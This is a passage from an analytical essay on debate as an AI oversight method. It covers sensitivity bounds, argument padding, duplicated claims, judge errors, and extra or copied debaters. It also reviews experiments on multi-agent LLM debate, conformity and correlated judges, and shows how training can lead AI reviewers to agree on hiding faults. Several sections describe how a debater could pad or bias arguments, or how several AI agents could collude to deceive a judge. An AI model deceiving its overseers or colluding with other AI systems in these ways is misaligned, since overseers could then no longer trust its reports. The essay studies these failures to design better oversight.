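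Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol of this kind can do much better. If every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ, then reaching the right conclusion with probability at least 1 − ε, whatever the facts are, takes at least (1 − 2ε)ρᵈ human judgements. This holds even if the checker sees the whole tree of sub-claims and Bob helps honestly. The reason is that however attention is divided among the 66 papers, a random group of 17 receives 17/66 of it on average, so some group of 17 receives no more than that, and the lies could all be in that group. With ρ = 4, d = 3 rounds and a 10% chance of error, the lower bound is 52 judgements and the protocol uses 147.

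The bound assumes that the checker can ask people questions but can't inspect how they reach their judgements. But *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) shows that if the answers follow a low-degree polynomial, a single query is enough to check a long computation, and no second debater is needed. Human judgement is unlikely to have that form.

### Padding the argument

Suppose Alice adds 101 sub-claims that the vote ignores, such as claims about the papers' fonts. Removing these sub-claims from a sensitive block leaves it sensitive, so putting weight on them would not help, and an optimal solution gives them none. The sensitivity stays at 66/17, and Bob still picks among the same 66 papers with the same probabilities.

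Picking uniformly from the whole list would be worse. The table shows the chance of picking a false answer in one round if Alice tells only as many lies as she needs. In the rows where every paper appears twice, a 99–99 tie counts as "no".

| Alice's list | Sensitivity | Bob's weights | Uniform choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 in favour | 3.9 | 26% | 17% |
| The same, plus 101 ignored sub-claims | 3.9 | 26% | 8.5% |
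| The same 99 papers, each listed twice | 4 | 26% | 17% |
| 50 of 99 in favour | 50 | 2% | 1% |
| The same, plus 101 ignored sub-claims | 50 | 2% | 0.5% |
| The same 99 papers, each listed twice | 100 | 2% | 1% |

Chen and colleagues call a computation robust if its output survives changes to some fraction of all the answers it uses, so their measure does suffer from this dilution. The vote with 66 papers in favour survives 16 changes, which is 16% of 99 answers but only 8% of 200, and halving this fraction roughly doubles the number of checks. In their protocol, however, the computation is fixed before the prover starts, so a dishonest prover cannot pad it.

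Duplicating sub-claims can raise the sensitivity, because the linear program treats two copies as separate facts, either of which could be wrong alone. If Alice lists every paper twice and claims that 100 of the 198 entries are in favour, changing one entry produces a tie, so the sensitivity doubles from 50 to 100. But a false claim about a paper makes both of its entries false, so Bob's actual chance of finding it stays at 2%. With a limit of 60, the protocol would accept Alice's original list and reject the doubled one, although they contain the same evidence.

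So the sensitivity check is not invariant to duplicates. This puts an honest Alice at a disadvantage, which she can avoid by removing the copies if she recognises them. Duplicates don't help a dishonest Alice, because the proof that Bob can catch her holds for any list that passes the check. They are also why the lower bound requires every final question to be different. An argument that asks the same question a hundred times may have a sensitivity of 100, even though one answer settles it.

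Padding that counts in the vote is far more dangerous. Suppose only 40 of the 99 papers support the assumption, and Alice adds 101 arithmetic truths as votes in favour. She now has 141 of the 200 votes, and Bob can't catch her because every answer is true. The sensitivity is 141/41, or about 3.4, which makes her argument look more robust than the honest vote of 66 to 33.

The protocol rules out this trick earlier. The agreed rule may accept a list of sub-claims only if correct answers to them would give the correct answer to the main claim. Alice's arithmetic would produce a yes whether or not the assumption is justified, so the rule must reject her list, and she loses. Listing every paper twice passes this test because it leaves the majority unchanged, but listing only the favourable papers twice might not. Li and colleagues assume that people can easily verify this property, and they let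 the rule reject lists that are correct but hard to verify. A subtle bias in the list, such as leaving out a group of unfavourable papers, could be much harder to spot than added arithmetic, and the theorem gives no protection if the rule accepts such a list.

### Why no refinement is needed

Li and colleagues call honest play a dominant strategy for both debaters. This is accurate for Alice if she can find a decomposition that passes the check and answer its sub-claims correctly, because she then wins every debate against any opponent. It is slightly inaccurate for Bob in a single run, because if he happened to know which paper Alice had lied about, he would do better to pick it than to follow the prescribed probabilities. With enough repetitions, he wins almost every time against a false answer by following those probabilities, so he could gain very little by departing from them.

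Ruth and Sam's game had a bad equilibrium even though accepting was dominant for Sam. This game has none because its payoffs are zero-sum. Let a win be worth 1 and a loss 0, and suppose Alice gives the wrong answer with probability λ. Alice can guarantee a win by being honest, so in any Nash equilibrium she must win for certain, which leaves Bob with a payoff of 0. But Bob could win with probability at least λ/ρᵈ by following the protocol. Since he can't improve his payoff in equilibrium, λ must be zero. Alice therefore answers correctly in every Nash equilibrium, and no refinement is needed to rule out dishonest ones.

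The argument also works when the debaters are only close to equilibrium. If neither can gain more than α by switching, Bob wins at most α as things stand and at most 2α by following the protocol, so

λ ≤ 2αρᵈ.

With ρ = 4, three rounds and α = 0.001, this allows up to 13% wrong answers. If the 293 runs count as one long game that Bob wins by winning any of them, the limit falls to about 0.2%. Repetition therefore strengthens the incentive to be honest and raises the chance of detecting a lie, but it makes the game much longer. These limits apply to each question separately, unlike the limit for prover-estimator debate.

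Bob's equilibrium behavior is less certain. If Alice is honest, he loses whichever paper he picks, so always picking the first one on the list is as good as any other strategy. Refinements based on mistakes don't rule this out, because it would be the right choice if most of Alice's mistakes concerned that paper. If Bob did always pick the first paper, Alice would have no immediate reason to stay honest, although he would have a reason to change as soon as she lied. The simplest remedy is to have ordinary software solve the linear program and draw the sub-claim. Only Alice would then have a strategy to choose, so there would be no question of which equilibrium to expect.

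Axioms of invariance apply only to irrelevant additions, but the guarantee here also covers relevant ones within the rules. Alice can't use a new way of lying to escape Bob's random choice, and Bob can't use a new way of objecting to defeat her if she is honest. In the original debate game, a more persuasive wrong answer was enough to make both debaters lie. Bob also doesn't have to match Alice's abilities. For example, the earlier false argument that a number is prime splits the possible factors into eight ranges and needs all eight sub-claims, so its sensitivity is 8. With a limit of 4, Alice loses at once. With a limit of 8, Bob finds the false range one time in eight, even if only Alice knows how to factor the number.

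### Actions outside the rules

The theorem doesn't cover a system that tampers with the record of the debate, manipulates the judge or hides harmful information in a correct answer. Developers have to limit such actions by other means. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* proposes keeping a research agent in an offline datacentre, letting it work for a fixed period such as 12 hours, and then resetting the datacentre. A second copy of the agent would answer developers' questions but couldn't run code, and the developers would monitor the conversations for manipulation attempts. The argument that these precautions are enough depends on security and on the system not being extremely superhuman, and no property of the debate's equilibria can replace that argument.

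### When the judge is wrong

The theorem treats the human verdict on the last sub-claim as correct by definition. If people make mistakes, repeating the debate can hurt an honest debater. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) analysed a person who questions a single model and rejects its claim as soon as a check fails. Each further check makes a false claim less likely to survive but gives a true claim another chance to be wrongly rejected. The same happens here if Alice must win all 293 runs. If the judge errs independently in 1% of runs, an honest Alice has only a 5% chance of winning them all.

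A less strict rule could allow Alice to lose some runs. An honest Alice would lose about 1% of them, and a dishonest one at least 2.5%. Distinguishing them with 99% confidence takes roughly 1,500 runs, about five times as many as with a perfect judge. That may be practical, but only if the judge's errors are random.

Consistent errors are worse, since Alice can steer the debate towards them. Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, suggested letting Bob overrule the judge on a small fraction of questions. Alice could then win only with an argument that still holds if any such fraction of the judge's answers is wrong. It is hard to decide which set of questions the fraction should be measured over. People may be wrong about very few of the questions they normally meet but about most of the unusual ones that trained debaters produce. A commenter raised the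 opposite problem, that all the questions relevant to one debate may be a tiny fraction of the total, in which case Bob could overrule every answer that an honest Alice needs.

A judge's errors during training may also multiply the debaters' mistakes. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* models debaters who must learn from verdicts alone what the judge accepts. In some cases, the best possible learner makes *m* mistakes with a perfect judge but at least on the order of *m* times *k* mistakes if the judge errs in *k* rounds. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the right answer after each attempt, the number is about *k* plus a smaller term. Debaters can therefore have a dominant strategy that is not easy to learn.

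### Questions without a robust argument

Some true claims have only sensitive arguments. Suppose exactly 50 of the 99 papers support the assumption, the limit is 4 and a person can judge each paper directly. The right answer is yes, but an honest Alice loses at once because her argument has a sensitivity of 50. She does better to exaggerate and claim that 66 papers are in favour. This passes the check but requires 16 false answers, which Bob misses 76% of the time. If she instead argues for the wrong answer by claiming that 66 papers are against, she needs 17 false answers, which Bob misses 74% of the time.

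In a single run, Alice's best strategy is to give the right answer with false evidence, and the wrong answer does almost as well. After many runs she loses with either answer, and the developers learn only that the protocol can't settle the question. This result is safe if they treat her loss as the lack of an answer rather than as proof that the claim is false.

A higher limit would admit more arguments, but the number of runs would rise steeply. With three rounds and a limit of 50, catching a lie with 99% probability takes about 576,000 runs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest instead that debaters give machine-checkable proofs for mathematical sub-claims and use debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. An argument about a large program or a legal contract may be hard to split this way, since it can depend on dozens of judgements that must all be right and that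 no proof checker can assess.

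## Extra agents and extra answers in real debates

Every protocol so far has two debaters. Suppose a judge hears any number of debaters and picks the winner at random, with each debater's chance proportional to its persuasiveness. If the honest debater has a persuasiveness of 3 and the dishonest one has 2, the honest debater wins 3/5 of the time, or 60%. If someone adds a copy of the dishonest debater that makes the same arguments, the honest debater wins only 3/7 of the time, or 43%, although the judge has learned nothing new. Against ten identical dishonest debaters, it would win 13% of the time.

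### Why the copy is not irrelevant

Adding a copied debater changes how well the original strategies work. It therefore fails the first question in the earlier test for additions, and an invariant theory doesn't have to ignore it. The honest debater's chance of winning falls by 17 percentage points, and the original dishonest debater's falls from 40% to 29%. Under the simplest definition of an embedding that Govindan and Wilson use, the original players' payoffs must match those from some combination of strategies in the original game. No combination can match here, because the two original debaters' chances always added up to 100% and now add up to 71%. Mertens's small worlds axiom doesn't apply either, since it covers only newcomers who don't affect the others' payoffs.

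Govindan and Wilson's 2025 definition is more lenient because it lets payoffs change as long as each original player still ranks its options in the same order. Whether a copy meets this condition depends on the rewards. Suppose the debaters choose their own answers, and an honest debater always has a persuasiveness of 3 and a liar 2. If each debater wins only when the judge picks that debater, honesty remains every debater's best choice, since a debater always earns a larger share with 3 than with 2. A copy would then lie only if someone had assigned it to.

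Now suppose that Bob controls a second debater, which repeats whatever he says, and that he wins if the judge picks either one. If Alice and Bob give the same answer, the judge tosses a coin between them. The table shows Bob's chance of winning:

| | Alice is honest | Alice lies |
|---|---|---|
| Bob is honest, no copy | 50% | 60% |
| Bob lies, no copy | 40% | 50% |
| Bob is honest, with a copy | 50% | 75% |
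| Bob lies, with a copy | 57% | 50% |

Without the copy, honesty strictly dominates lying for both debaters. With it, Bob does better to disagree with Alice, and she does better to agree with him. In the only equilibrium, Alice is honest 78% of the time and Bob 22%. The judge picks the true answer 47% of the time, down from every time without the copy. An invariant theory's prediction should change here, because the copy has changed each debater's incentives. The problem is the judging rule, which gives an argument twice the weight if two debaters make it.

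The rule is a standard model of choice. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) describes it as Luce's choice axiom. Under this axiom, the ratio between two options' chances of being chosen never depends on the other options, a property called independence of irrelevant alternatives. The example has this property, since the odds between the honest debater and the original dishonest one are 3 to 2 with or without the copy. So a judge can satisfy this kind of independence and still be easy to sway with copies. A well-known objection, which goes back to Debreu, is often illustrated by saying that painting half of a city's buses a different colour shouldn't win the buses passengers from cars. Under a rival model called elimination by aspects, the two copies would split the original 40% and honesty would keep its 60%.

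### Comparing debaters in pairs

The judge could instead hear the debaters two at a time and choose the one that beats every rival more than half the time. The honest debater would still be chosen, because it wins 60% of its contests against the original liar and 60% against the copy. The judge has to repeat each contest enough times to see that the honest debater wins more than half. If the honest debater faced each liar once and had to win both contests, it would succeed just 36% of the time, assuming the results were independent.

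Adding up points from the comparisons can let a copy of a liar change the winner. Suppose three of five judges rank the honest debater first, the original liar second and its copy third. The other two rank the original liar first, the copy second and the honest debater third. The Borda count, a common voting rule, gives 2 points for a first place, 1 for a second and 0 for a third. The original liar wins with 7 points to the honest debater's 6, even though the honest debater would beat either liar by three votes to two and would have won without the copy.

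Social choice theorists call resistance to such copies "independence of clones", a criterion Tideman introduced in 1987. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) points out that the Borda count, which is implicit in some standard ways of training models on human feedback, badly violates this criterion. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) extends this to near-copies and gives cases where standard training algorithms fail. Near-copies are the more realistic threat in debate because a model can easily reword an argument.

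Pairwise comparison removes the advantage of copying a lie, but a debater can still gain by finding a more effective lie. A second wrong answer that beats the right one, as in the table for the original debate game, could prevent the right answer from winning. There may also be no debater that beats all the others, in which case the judge needs another rule.

### Experiments that added debaters

In most experiments called "multi-agent debate", several models answer a question, read one another's answers, revise their own and then vote or settle on a consensus. Unlike the contests that Irving and colleagues proposed, these experiments have no winner or loser, and the researchers don't usually train the models for the task. The results therefore can't test a prediction about equilibrium, but they can show whether a group's answer depends on additions that carry no new information.

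Larger groups of agents are often slightly more accurate. In *Voting or Consensus?* (2025), accuracy on a set of reasoning questions rose slightly as the number of agents went from one to ten. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) reports that going from two agents to six raised accuracy from 53.4% to 56.6% on mathematics problems and from 66.6% to 70.2% on problems with images. These gains may not come from the discussion, since more agents also make more attempts at each question.

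In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of seeing other agents' answers from the effect of reconsidering one's own. For each of three open-weight models, they ran three copies on 2,400 questions and compared debate with a control in which each copy reconsidered its answer alone for the same number of rounds. Debate beat a simple vote on the initial answers by about one percentage point for two of the models, with no clear gain for the third. But compared with the control, debate raised the share of questions on which all three copies agreed on a wrong answer by 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) reports that, for three models on a hard set of exam questions, correcting answers in isolation worked at least as well as debate.

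Batra and colleagues also found that 49% to 65% of the answers that changed during debate were settled before the model wrote any reasoning of its own, compared with 13% to 35% in the control. Much of the reasoning a reader would see in such a debate therefore came after the decision.

A weak debater can do more damage than a copy. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, formed groups of three from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and the weaker Mistral-7B. Each group answered 100 questions per subject in two rounds of debate, and the researchers repeated this five times. The table gives the accuracy of a majority vote before and after debate:

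| Group | Exam questions (MMLU) | School mathematics (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|
| Three Llama | 61.6% → 57.8% | 87.6% → 84.2% |
| Two Llama, one Mistral | 51.8% → 43.6% | 82.6% → 75.8% |
| Three GPT | 81.4% → 82.2% | 94.0% → 94.4% |
| Two GPT, one Mistral | 82.8% → 80.8% | 93.4% → 93.0% |

Mistral replaced a stronger model instead of joining as a fourth debater, so part of the loss comes from losing the stronger model's vote. That explains the lower accuracy before debate, but not why debate then reduced the Llama group's accuracy by about twice as much as it had before the replacement. For the GPT groups, the differences are within the margin of error.

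The experiment closest to the copied debater is in *BELLE* (2025), which describes a question-answering system with debaters for and against. With three debaters, two argued for one side and one for the other. The paper reports that debate worked better when the sides were equal and that performance fell as debaters were added. However, the scores it gives as evidence of the fall rise from 63.3 to 63.8, so they are weak support for either conclusion.

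A model's response to a group also depends on the group's record. Weng, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, had six other agents answer five questions wrongly and then a final one correctly. Llama3-70B got the final question wrong in 69.9% of the cases it had answered correctly alone, apparently because it had learned to distrust the group. With one earlier question instead of five, the figure was 62.3%. Group size seems to matter less. In *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), ten other participants often swayed newer models no more than five did, and size mattered less than how close the group's answer was to one the model might have given itself. A proportional rule, under which every extra copy takes a further share, doesn't describe these models well.

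Even meaningless group labels can change how often a model adopts a wrong answer. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, showed each of 12 open-weight models seven identical wrong answers from other participants. On average, the models switched from their own answer to the wrong one 13.3% of the time. This fell to 4.2% when the researchers told a model that it belonged to "Group Blue" and the others to "Group Green". In Asch's experiments with people, adding one ally who gave the correct answer cut conformity from about 32% to 5.5%. But when the researchers added such an ally from the other group, and the wrong majority came from the model's own group, conformity rose from 16.7% to 21.4%. Asking the models to reason step by step halved the original 13.3% rate and removed most of the effect of the labels.

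An agent with no stake in the answer can also change the outcome. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) gave a misleading passage to some of the debaters in a group of three, none of whom intended to deceive. They then added a verifier, an agent that listed unsupported claims before the vote. Adding it changed between 2% and 25% of the final answers, but never raised accuracy and sometimes lowered it by 7 or 8 points. Irrelevant passages did less harm, usually changing a single model's accuracy by 6 points or less, although in one case it fell by 19.

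Adding agents can change how AI systems behave even when there is no debate. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared one agent with a team of nine running on the same model. The task was to build software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. It had a safety goal of catching nearly all cases and a business goal of limiting costs, and it was impossible to meet both. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught by the team's software was 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with two other models and at most 5 with the remaining two. Team members checked the whole system less often and were more likely to ignore problems outside their own part. The extra agents were not irrelevant additions, since a manager divided the work among them. But every agent had the same goals as the single agent,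 so a designer who splits one side of a debate among several honest agents can't assume that the team will argue as one honest agent would.

### Adding an answer that nobody would choose

A judge's list of answers can grow even if the number of debaters doesn't. Rajput and colleagues tested the effect of a longer list on jev-1.13.0, a commercial model that reads a text and returns a probability for each option on a list. They fixed their hypotheses in advance and made 299,463 calls, mostly to sort customers' requests by purpose. They started with the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, added a third option, and measured how the odds between the first two changed, allowing for random variation between identical calls.

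Every kind of addition changed the odds. A completely unrelated option received at most 0.1% of the probability, but it typically shifted the odds enough to turn an even chance into 55%. These shifts slightly favoured the right answer on average, but could go either way on a given question. If the honest answer would win a debate 52% of the time, a shift of this size towards the lie would reduce that to 47% and make lying the dominant strategy. With 255 options on the list, the typical shift would turn an even chance into 73%, and unrelated options tended to favour the wrong answer.

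Adding a paraphrase of an answer is the direct counterpart of copying a debater. On questions where both original answers had a real chance, adding a paraphrase of the wrong answer reduced the average probability Jev gave the right one from 65.6% to 64.0%. Under Luce's rule, it would have fallen to about 49%. The paraphrase took its probability mostly from the original wrong answer, so copies affect Jev much less than the judge in the opening example. Another system in the study, Kev-4B, scores each option separately and then scales the scores to add up to 1. It behaved almost exactly as Luce's rule predicts. Adding unrelated options to lengthen the list from 2 to 255 lowered accuracy on the harder questions from 74.7% to 57.8% for Kev-4B and from 72.9% to 62.7% for Jev.

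Scoring each option separately can remove the dependence on the list, but it lowers accuracy. When Rajput and colleagues asked Jev a separate yes-or-no question about each option, adding options had almost no effect on the scores. However, the highest-scoring option was then right 8.7 percentage points less often, and with 128 options accuracy was 69.3% instead of 84.9%. Comparing answers directly seems to give the model useful information that separate questions lose. A debate designer who wants an accurate judge may therefore have to accept that its verdict depends somewhat on the list.

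People's choices can also depend on options they would never choose. *Associative Networks in Decision Making* (2026) summarises experiments on the attraction effect, in which adding an option that is clearly worse than one alternative makes people more likely to choose that alternative. This can happen even when people can see the worse option but can't choose it. A debater with a human judge could therefore gain if the list of answers included a clearly worse version of its own. This could backfire with Jev, because an added option similar to the wrong answer drew support away from the wrong answer. The absurd answer in the earlier example mattered only if a debater gave it by mistake. The attraction effect changes the judge's preferences, and therefore the debaters' payoffs, so the added answer is not irrelevant even if no debater ever gives it.

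Speaking order also affects the outcome. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025), the judge favoured whichever debater spoke second, regardless of which models were debating. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that whether the correct debater spoke first affected GPT-4o as a judge more than it affected a smaller model. In Becker and colleagues' debates, the other agents adopted a misinformed agent's answer in 24% to 62% of cases when that agent spoke last and in at most 17% when it spoke first. With two debaters, a designer can cancel this bias by running each debate in both orders, as Irving and colleagues suggested, but covering every order takes six runs with three debaters and 120 with five.

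### Debates with the answers fixed in advance

Many debate experiments can't detect these problems because the researchers choose the answers. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), each of two debaters must defend one of two opposing statements for three rounds without conceding. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) uses a single proposed answer, which a critic can challenge. Both designs are suited to testing whether debate helps a judge recognise the truth, but they don't test whether a debater would choose to tell it.

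*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) comes closer to measuring incentives. The judge gives probabilities for two preset answers, and the benchmark distinguishes the judge's confidence in the true answer when a model argues for it from the judge's confidence in the false answer when a model argues for that one. These two numbers come from different debates and need not add up to 1, so comparing them shows whether a model does better by arguing for the true answer than for the preset false one. A model that could pick any answer might find a more convincing false answer, which the benchmark score would not reflect.

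A more direct test would keep the questions, judge and debaters the same and change only the list of answers. One version would have two answers, another would add a rewording of the wrong answer, and a third would add an absurd answer. The debaters would choose which answer to defend. If the rewording made honest answers lose more often, the designers would know that the judge was counting copies. If the debaters switched to an answer that the designers hadn't thought of, the protocol would not be robust, whatever theory of equilibrium they preferred.

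### When separate agents are not independent

Designers often add agents in the hope that they will catch one another's mistakes. This works only if the agents make different mistakes. If *n* judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, their votes carry roughly as much weight as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent votes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), ρ was 0.39 for a panel of nine models, which gives 2.18 votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. *SynthAVE* (2026) estimates that 21 judges of product labels were worth about 2.6 votes, with a correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between families. At its overall average of 0.36, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth less than 2.8 votes.

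Mixing models from different developers helps a little. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten open-weight judges were worth 3.51 independent votes, and changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate their shared errors. Discussion makes answers even less independent. When Batra and colleagues had three copies of a model debate for twelve rounds on questions where they initially disagreed, their final answers were worth between 1.02 and 1.07 independent votes, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 when the copies reconsidered alone.

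Shared errors matter for contests too. If both debaters come from the same model, they may share blind spots, and then neither will challenge a false claim that the other makes sincerely. Equilibrium analysis doesn't reveal this problem if it assumes that the honest debater can find the best reply.

The agents might also cooperate on purpose. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) lists the possibility that advanced debaters work together to deceive the judge as a limitation. In a two-player zero-sum debate, they would need a common interest outside the game, which shared training could give them. With three debaters, two can gain at the third's expense even if the total reward is fixed. Suppose the judge accepts the majority's answer and divides one point equally among the debaters who gave it. If all three are honest, each gets a third of a point. This is a Nash equilibrium, because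 a debater who lies alone gets nothing. But two debaters who switch together to the same lie get half a point each, so a proof that honesty is an equilibrium doesn't rule out collusion.

The Alignment Project lists the precise definition of independence that such protocols need as an open problem. Its agenda also raises the possibility that AI systems coordinate without communicating, so preventing communication between the agents is not enough. Copies of one model are especially able to coordinate this way, because each can predict what the other will do by considering what it would do itself. This would be harder for models from different developers, but they could still collude if they could exchange messages. A designer who adds debaters therefore has to consider the agents' training as well as the rules of the debate.

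## Training on a game with copied strategies

Listing a strategy twice in a game can change the result of training, even though the copy changes nobody's incentives and an invariant theory makes the same prediction with or without it. This is the strongest objection to using invariance to predict what AI systems will do, and a game with two strategies is enough to illustrate it.

### Two reviewers who are paid to agree

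Suppose two AI reviewers check another system's work. The developer can't judge the work directly, so it rewards the reviewers for agreeing. Each reviewer can report faults honestly or hide them. If both report honestly, each gets 1.2. If both hide faults, each gets 1. If they disagree, neither gets anything.

Let *h* be the probability that each reviewer is honest. Honesty then earns 1.2*h* on average and dishonesty earns 1 − *h*. The two are equal when *h* is 1/2.2, or about 0.45. Reviewers that shift weight towards whatever pays more will become honest if they both start above this threshold and dishonest if they both start below it. *Iterated crowdsourcing dilemma game* (2014) gives the general formula. If πᵢⱼ is the payoff of strategy *i* against strategy *j*, the share of starting points that lead to strategy 1 is

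(π₁₁ − π₂₁) / (π₁₁ + π₂₂ − π₁₂ − π₂₁).

Here that is 1.2/2.2, so about 55% of starting points lead to honesty.

If training starts with equal weight on each strategy, *h* is one half and the reviewers learn to be honest. But if the game lists the dishonest strategy twice, as two wordings of the same false report that count as agreeing with each other, equal weight on the three strategies makes *h* one third. The honest strategy then earns 0.4 and each dishonest wording earns 0.67, so the reviewers learn to be dishonest. With *m* honest wordings and *n* dishonest ones, the reviewers learn to be honest only if *n* is less than 1.2*m*.

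### Self-enforcing play and predicted play

Kohlberg and Mertens distinguished strategic stability from the dynamic stability of a process in which players adjust their behaviour over time, and they did not present their theory as an account of learning. The two kinds of stability differ in the reviewers' game, which has a third equilibrium where each reviewer is honest with probability 5/11. This equilibrium survives every small error in the players' strategies, so it is strategically stable. But if both reviewers become slightly more honest, honesty gives them a higher payoff than dishonesty, and learning moves them further from the equilibrium.

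Hillas and Kohlberg "make no claim" that the strategies people actually play should be invariant. They argue that a change which leaves the players' incentives the same can't affect which behaviour is self-enforcing. They accept that other things, perhaps even the players' names, may affect which self-enforcing behaviour occurs. They also distinguish refinement, which removes equilibria that are not self-enforcing, from selection, which picks one of those that remain.

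The copied strategy changes only which equilibrium training reaches. Stability permits honest agreement, dishonest agreement and the mixed equilibrium in both versions of the game, and training ends at one of these each time. But the example refutes a forecast based on a rule that selects the equilibrium with the highest payoffs, because that rule picks honest agreement with or without the copy, while training on the larger game ends in dishonest agreement.

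The best reply to the objection is that learning and strategic stability agree on more than it suggests. Boone and Mertikopoulos (2023), in *The equivalence of dynamic and strategic stability under regularized learning in games*, studied a large family of learning rules that give more weight to strategies with higher total payoffs. A set formed by choosing some strategies for each player is closed under better replies if any player who leaves it while the others stay gets a lower payoff. They proved that such a set attracts learning from nearby and holds it there exactly when it is closed under better replies. Sets closed under better replies also meet Kohlberg and Mertens's requirements for strategic stability.

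Earlier theorems covered only single points and showed that learning settles at a point exactly when it is a strict equilibrium, where every player would lose by switching. Adding the copy changes their results, because a dishonest reviewer can then switch wordings without losing anything. The two dishonest wordings together are closed under better replies, as the single one was before, and so is honest agreement. The theorem about sets therefore gives the same two places where learning can settle in both games, once we count the copies as one strategy.

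Demichelis and Ritzberger, in *From evolutionary to strategic stability*, reach a related result using the index of a connected set of equilibria. A process in a broad class can settle on such a set only if the index equals the set's Euler characteristic, a number that describes its shape. If the two are equal and nonzero, the set contains a strategically stable set. In the reviewers' game, each of the two kinds of agreement has an index of 1 and the mixed equilibrium has an index of −1. A single point has an Euler characteristic of 1, so no process in the class settles on the mixed equilibrium. After we add the copy, dishonest agreement becomes a square of equilibria, because each reviewer can divide its weight between the two wordings in any way. A square also has an Euler characteristic of 1, so the conclusions don't change.

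In *Evolution and Strategic Stability*, Swinkels (1992) had already identified a condition that is natural in models of evolution and ensures that a set of strategies contains a stable set. These results all give conditions under which learning implies stability, but they do not show that training will find every stable outcome, or the best one.

This reply is enough for oversight only when every outcome that attracts learning is honest. Copies can then change how long training takes but not which outcomes it can settle on. In the reviewers' game, dishonest agreement passes every test that honest agreement passes, so safety depends on which of the two training selects, and invariance does not help predict that.

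### How a copy affects the update

Exponential weights, also called Hedge, is a standard learning rule in the family that Boone and Mertikopoulos studied. If *x*ᵢ is the probability of strategy *i* and *u*ᵢ is its average payoff against the other player's current behaviour, the update is

*x*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = *x*ᵢ(*t*) exp(γ*u*ᵢ) / Σⱼ *x*ⱼ(*t*) exp(γ*u*ⱼ),

where γ is the learning rate. With γ = 1 and equal starting weights, the first update moves honesty from 50% to 52.5% in the original game, and from 33.3% to 27.7% in the game with the copy.

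Two copies of a strategy always have the same payoff, so the rule multiplies their weights by the same factor, and their total weight changes as a single strategy's would. Adding a copy therefore affects training only by changing the starting weights. If the reviewers start with one half on honesty and one quarter on each dishonest wording, they follow the same path as in the original game and become honest. The same is true of the replicator equation, which describes the rule when the steps are very small.

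Exponential weights is also unaffected by the payoff changes that Hillas and Kohlberg regard as irrelevant, such as subtracting 7 from a player's payoffs whenever the other player makes a particular choice. The subtraction multiplies the top and bottom of the formula by the same factor, which cancels.

With other rules, copies can matter even if the total starting weights are the same. A projected gradient rule adds to each probability an amount proportional to the strategy's payoff, then subtracts the same number from all of them to make them add up to 1. A basic policy gradient, a simple form of the methods that developers use to train language models by reinforcement, adjusts a score for each strategy by an amount that also depends on how often the model uses it. The table shows what the reviewers learn in the game with the copy:

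| Learning rule | Equal weight on all three strategies | One half on honesty, one quarter on each copy |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential weights | Dishonesty | Honesty, at the original speed |
| Best reply to the other's past behaviour | Dishonesty | Honesty, at the original speed |
| Projected gradient | Dishonesty | Honesty, 4/3 as fast |
| Basic policy gradient | Dishonesty | Honesty, 3/4 as fast |

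A change in speed can change the outcome if the reviewers start from different points. Suppose they use projected gradients, and the first starts at 60% honest and the second at 32%. The first becomes less honest because its partner is mostly dishonest, while the second becomes more honest. In the original game, they meet above the threshold and both end up honest. If only the first reviewer has a copy of the dishonest strategy, it moves a third faster, and both end up dishonest.

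In the reviewers' game, the threshold is the same for every rule in the table as long as both reviewers start alike. In other games, the learning rule can change which equilibrium is reached. *Learning by replicator and best-response* (Castro, 2016) cites examples in which almost no starting point leads to the same stable equilibrium under the replicator equation as under best replies, and gives conditions under which more starting points do. A forecast therefore has to specify the learning rule as well as the game.

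A learning rule can be designed to largely ignore copies. Mertikopoulos and Sandholm (2024), in *Nested replicator dynamics, nested logit choice, and similarity-based learning*, studied learners that sort their strategies into groups of similar ones. Under the nested logit rule, a learner in effect chooses a group first and then a strategy within it. A parameter μ between 0 and 1 sets how much a group's size matters. If all strategies start with the same score, two copies of dishonesty together count as 2^μ strategies, so honesty starts with a weight of 1/(1 + 2^μ). The reviewers then learn to be honest if μ is below about 0.26. When μ is 1, the rule is the ordinary one and they learn to be dishonest.

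As a side effect of grouping, a strategy can lose weight because it does worse than similar strategies, even if it does better than most others. Mertikopoulos and Sandholm proved that the main long-run results still hold. Strictly dominated strategies disappear, strict equilibria attract the learning process, and if the process converges, it converges to a Nash equilibrium. But someone has to decide in advance which strategies are similar, which in debate means recognising that two arguments make the same point.

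A language model's earlier training gives it unequal starting probabilities for the reports it could write, and these already cover most rewordings of a lie. The fact that a lie can be worded a thousand ways therefore doesn't by itself change how likely the model is to lie when training on the game starts. Copies matter if they change that probability, for example because the developer gives the model a menu that lists the lie twice.

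### Copies of a lie in a debate

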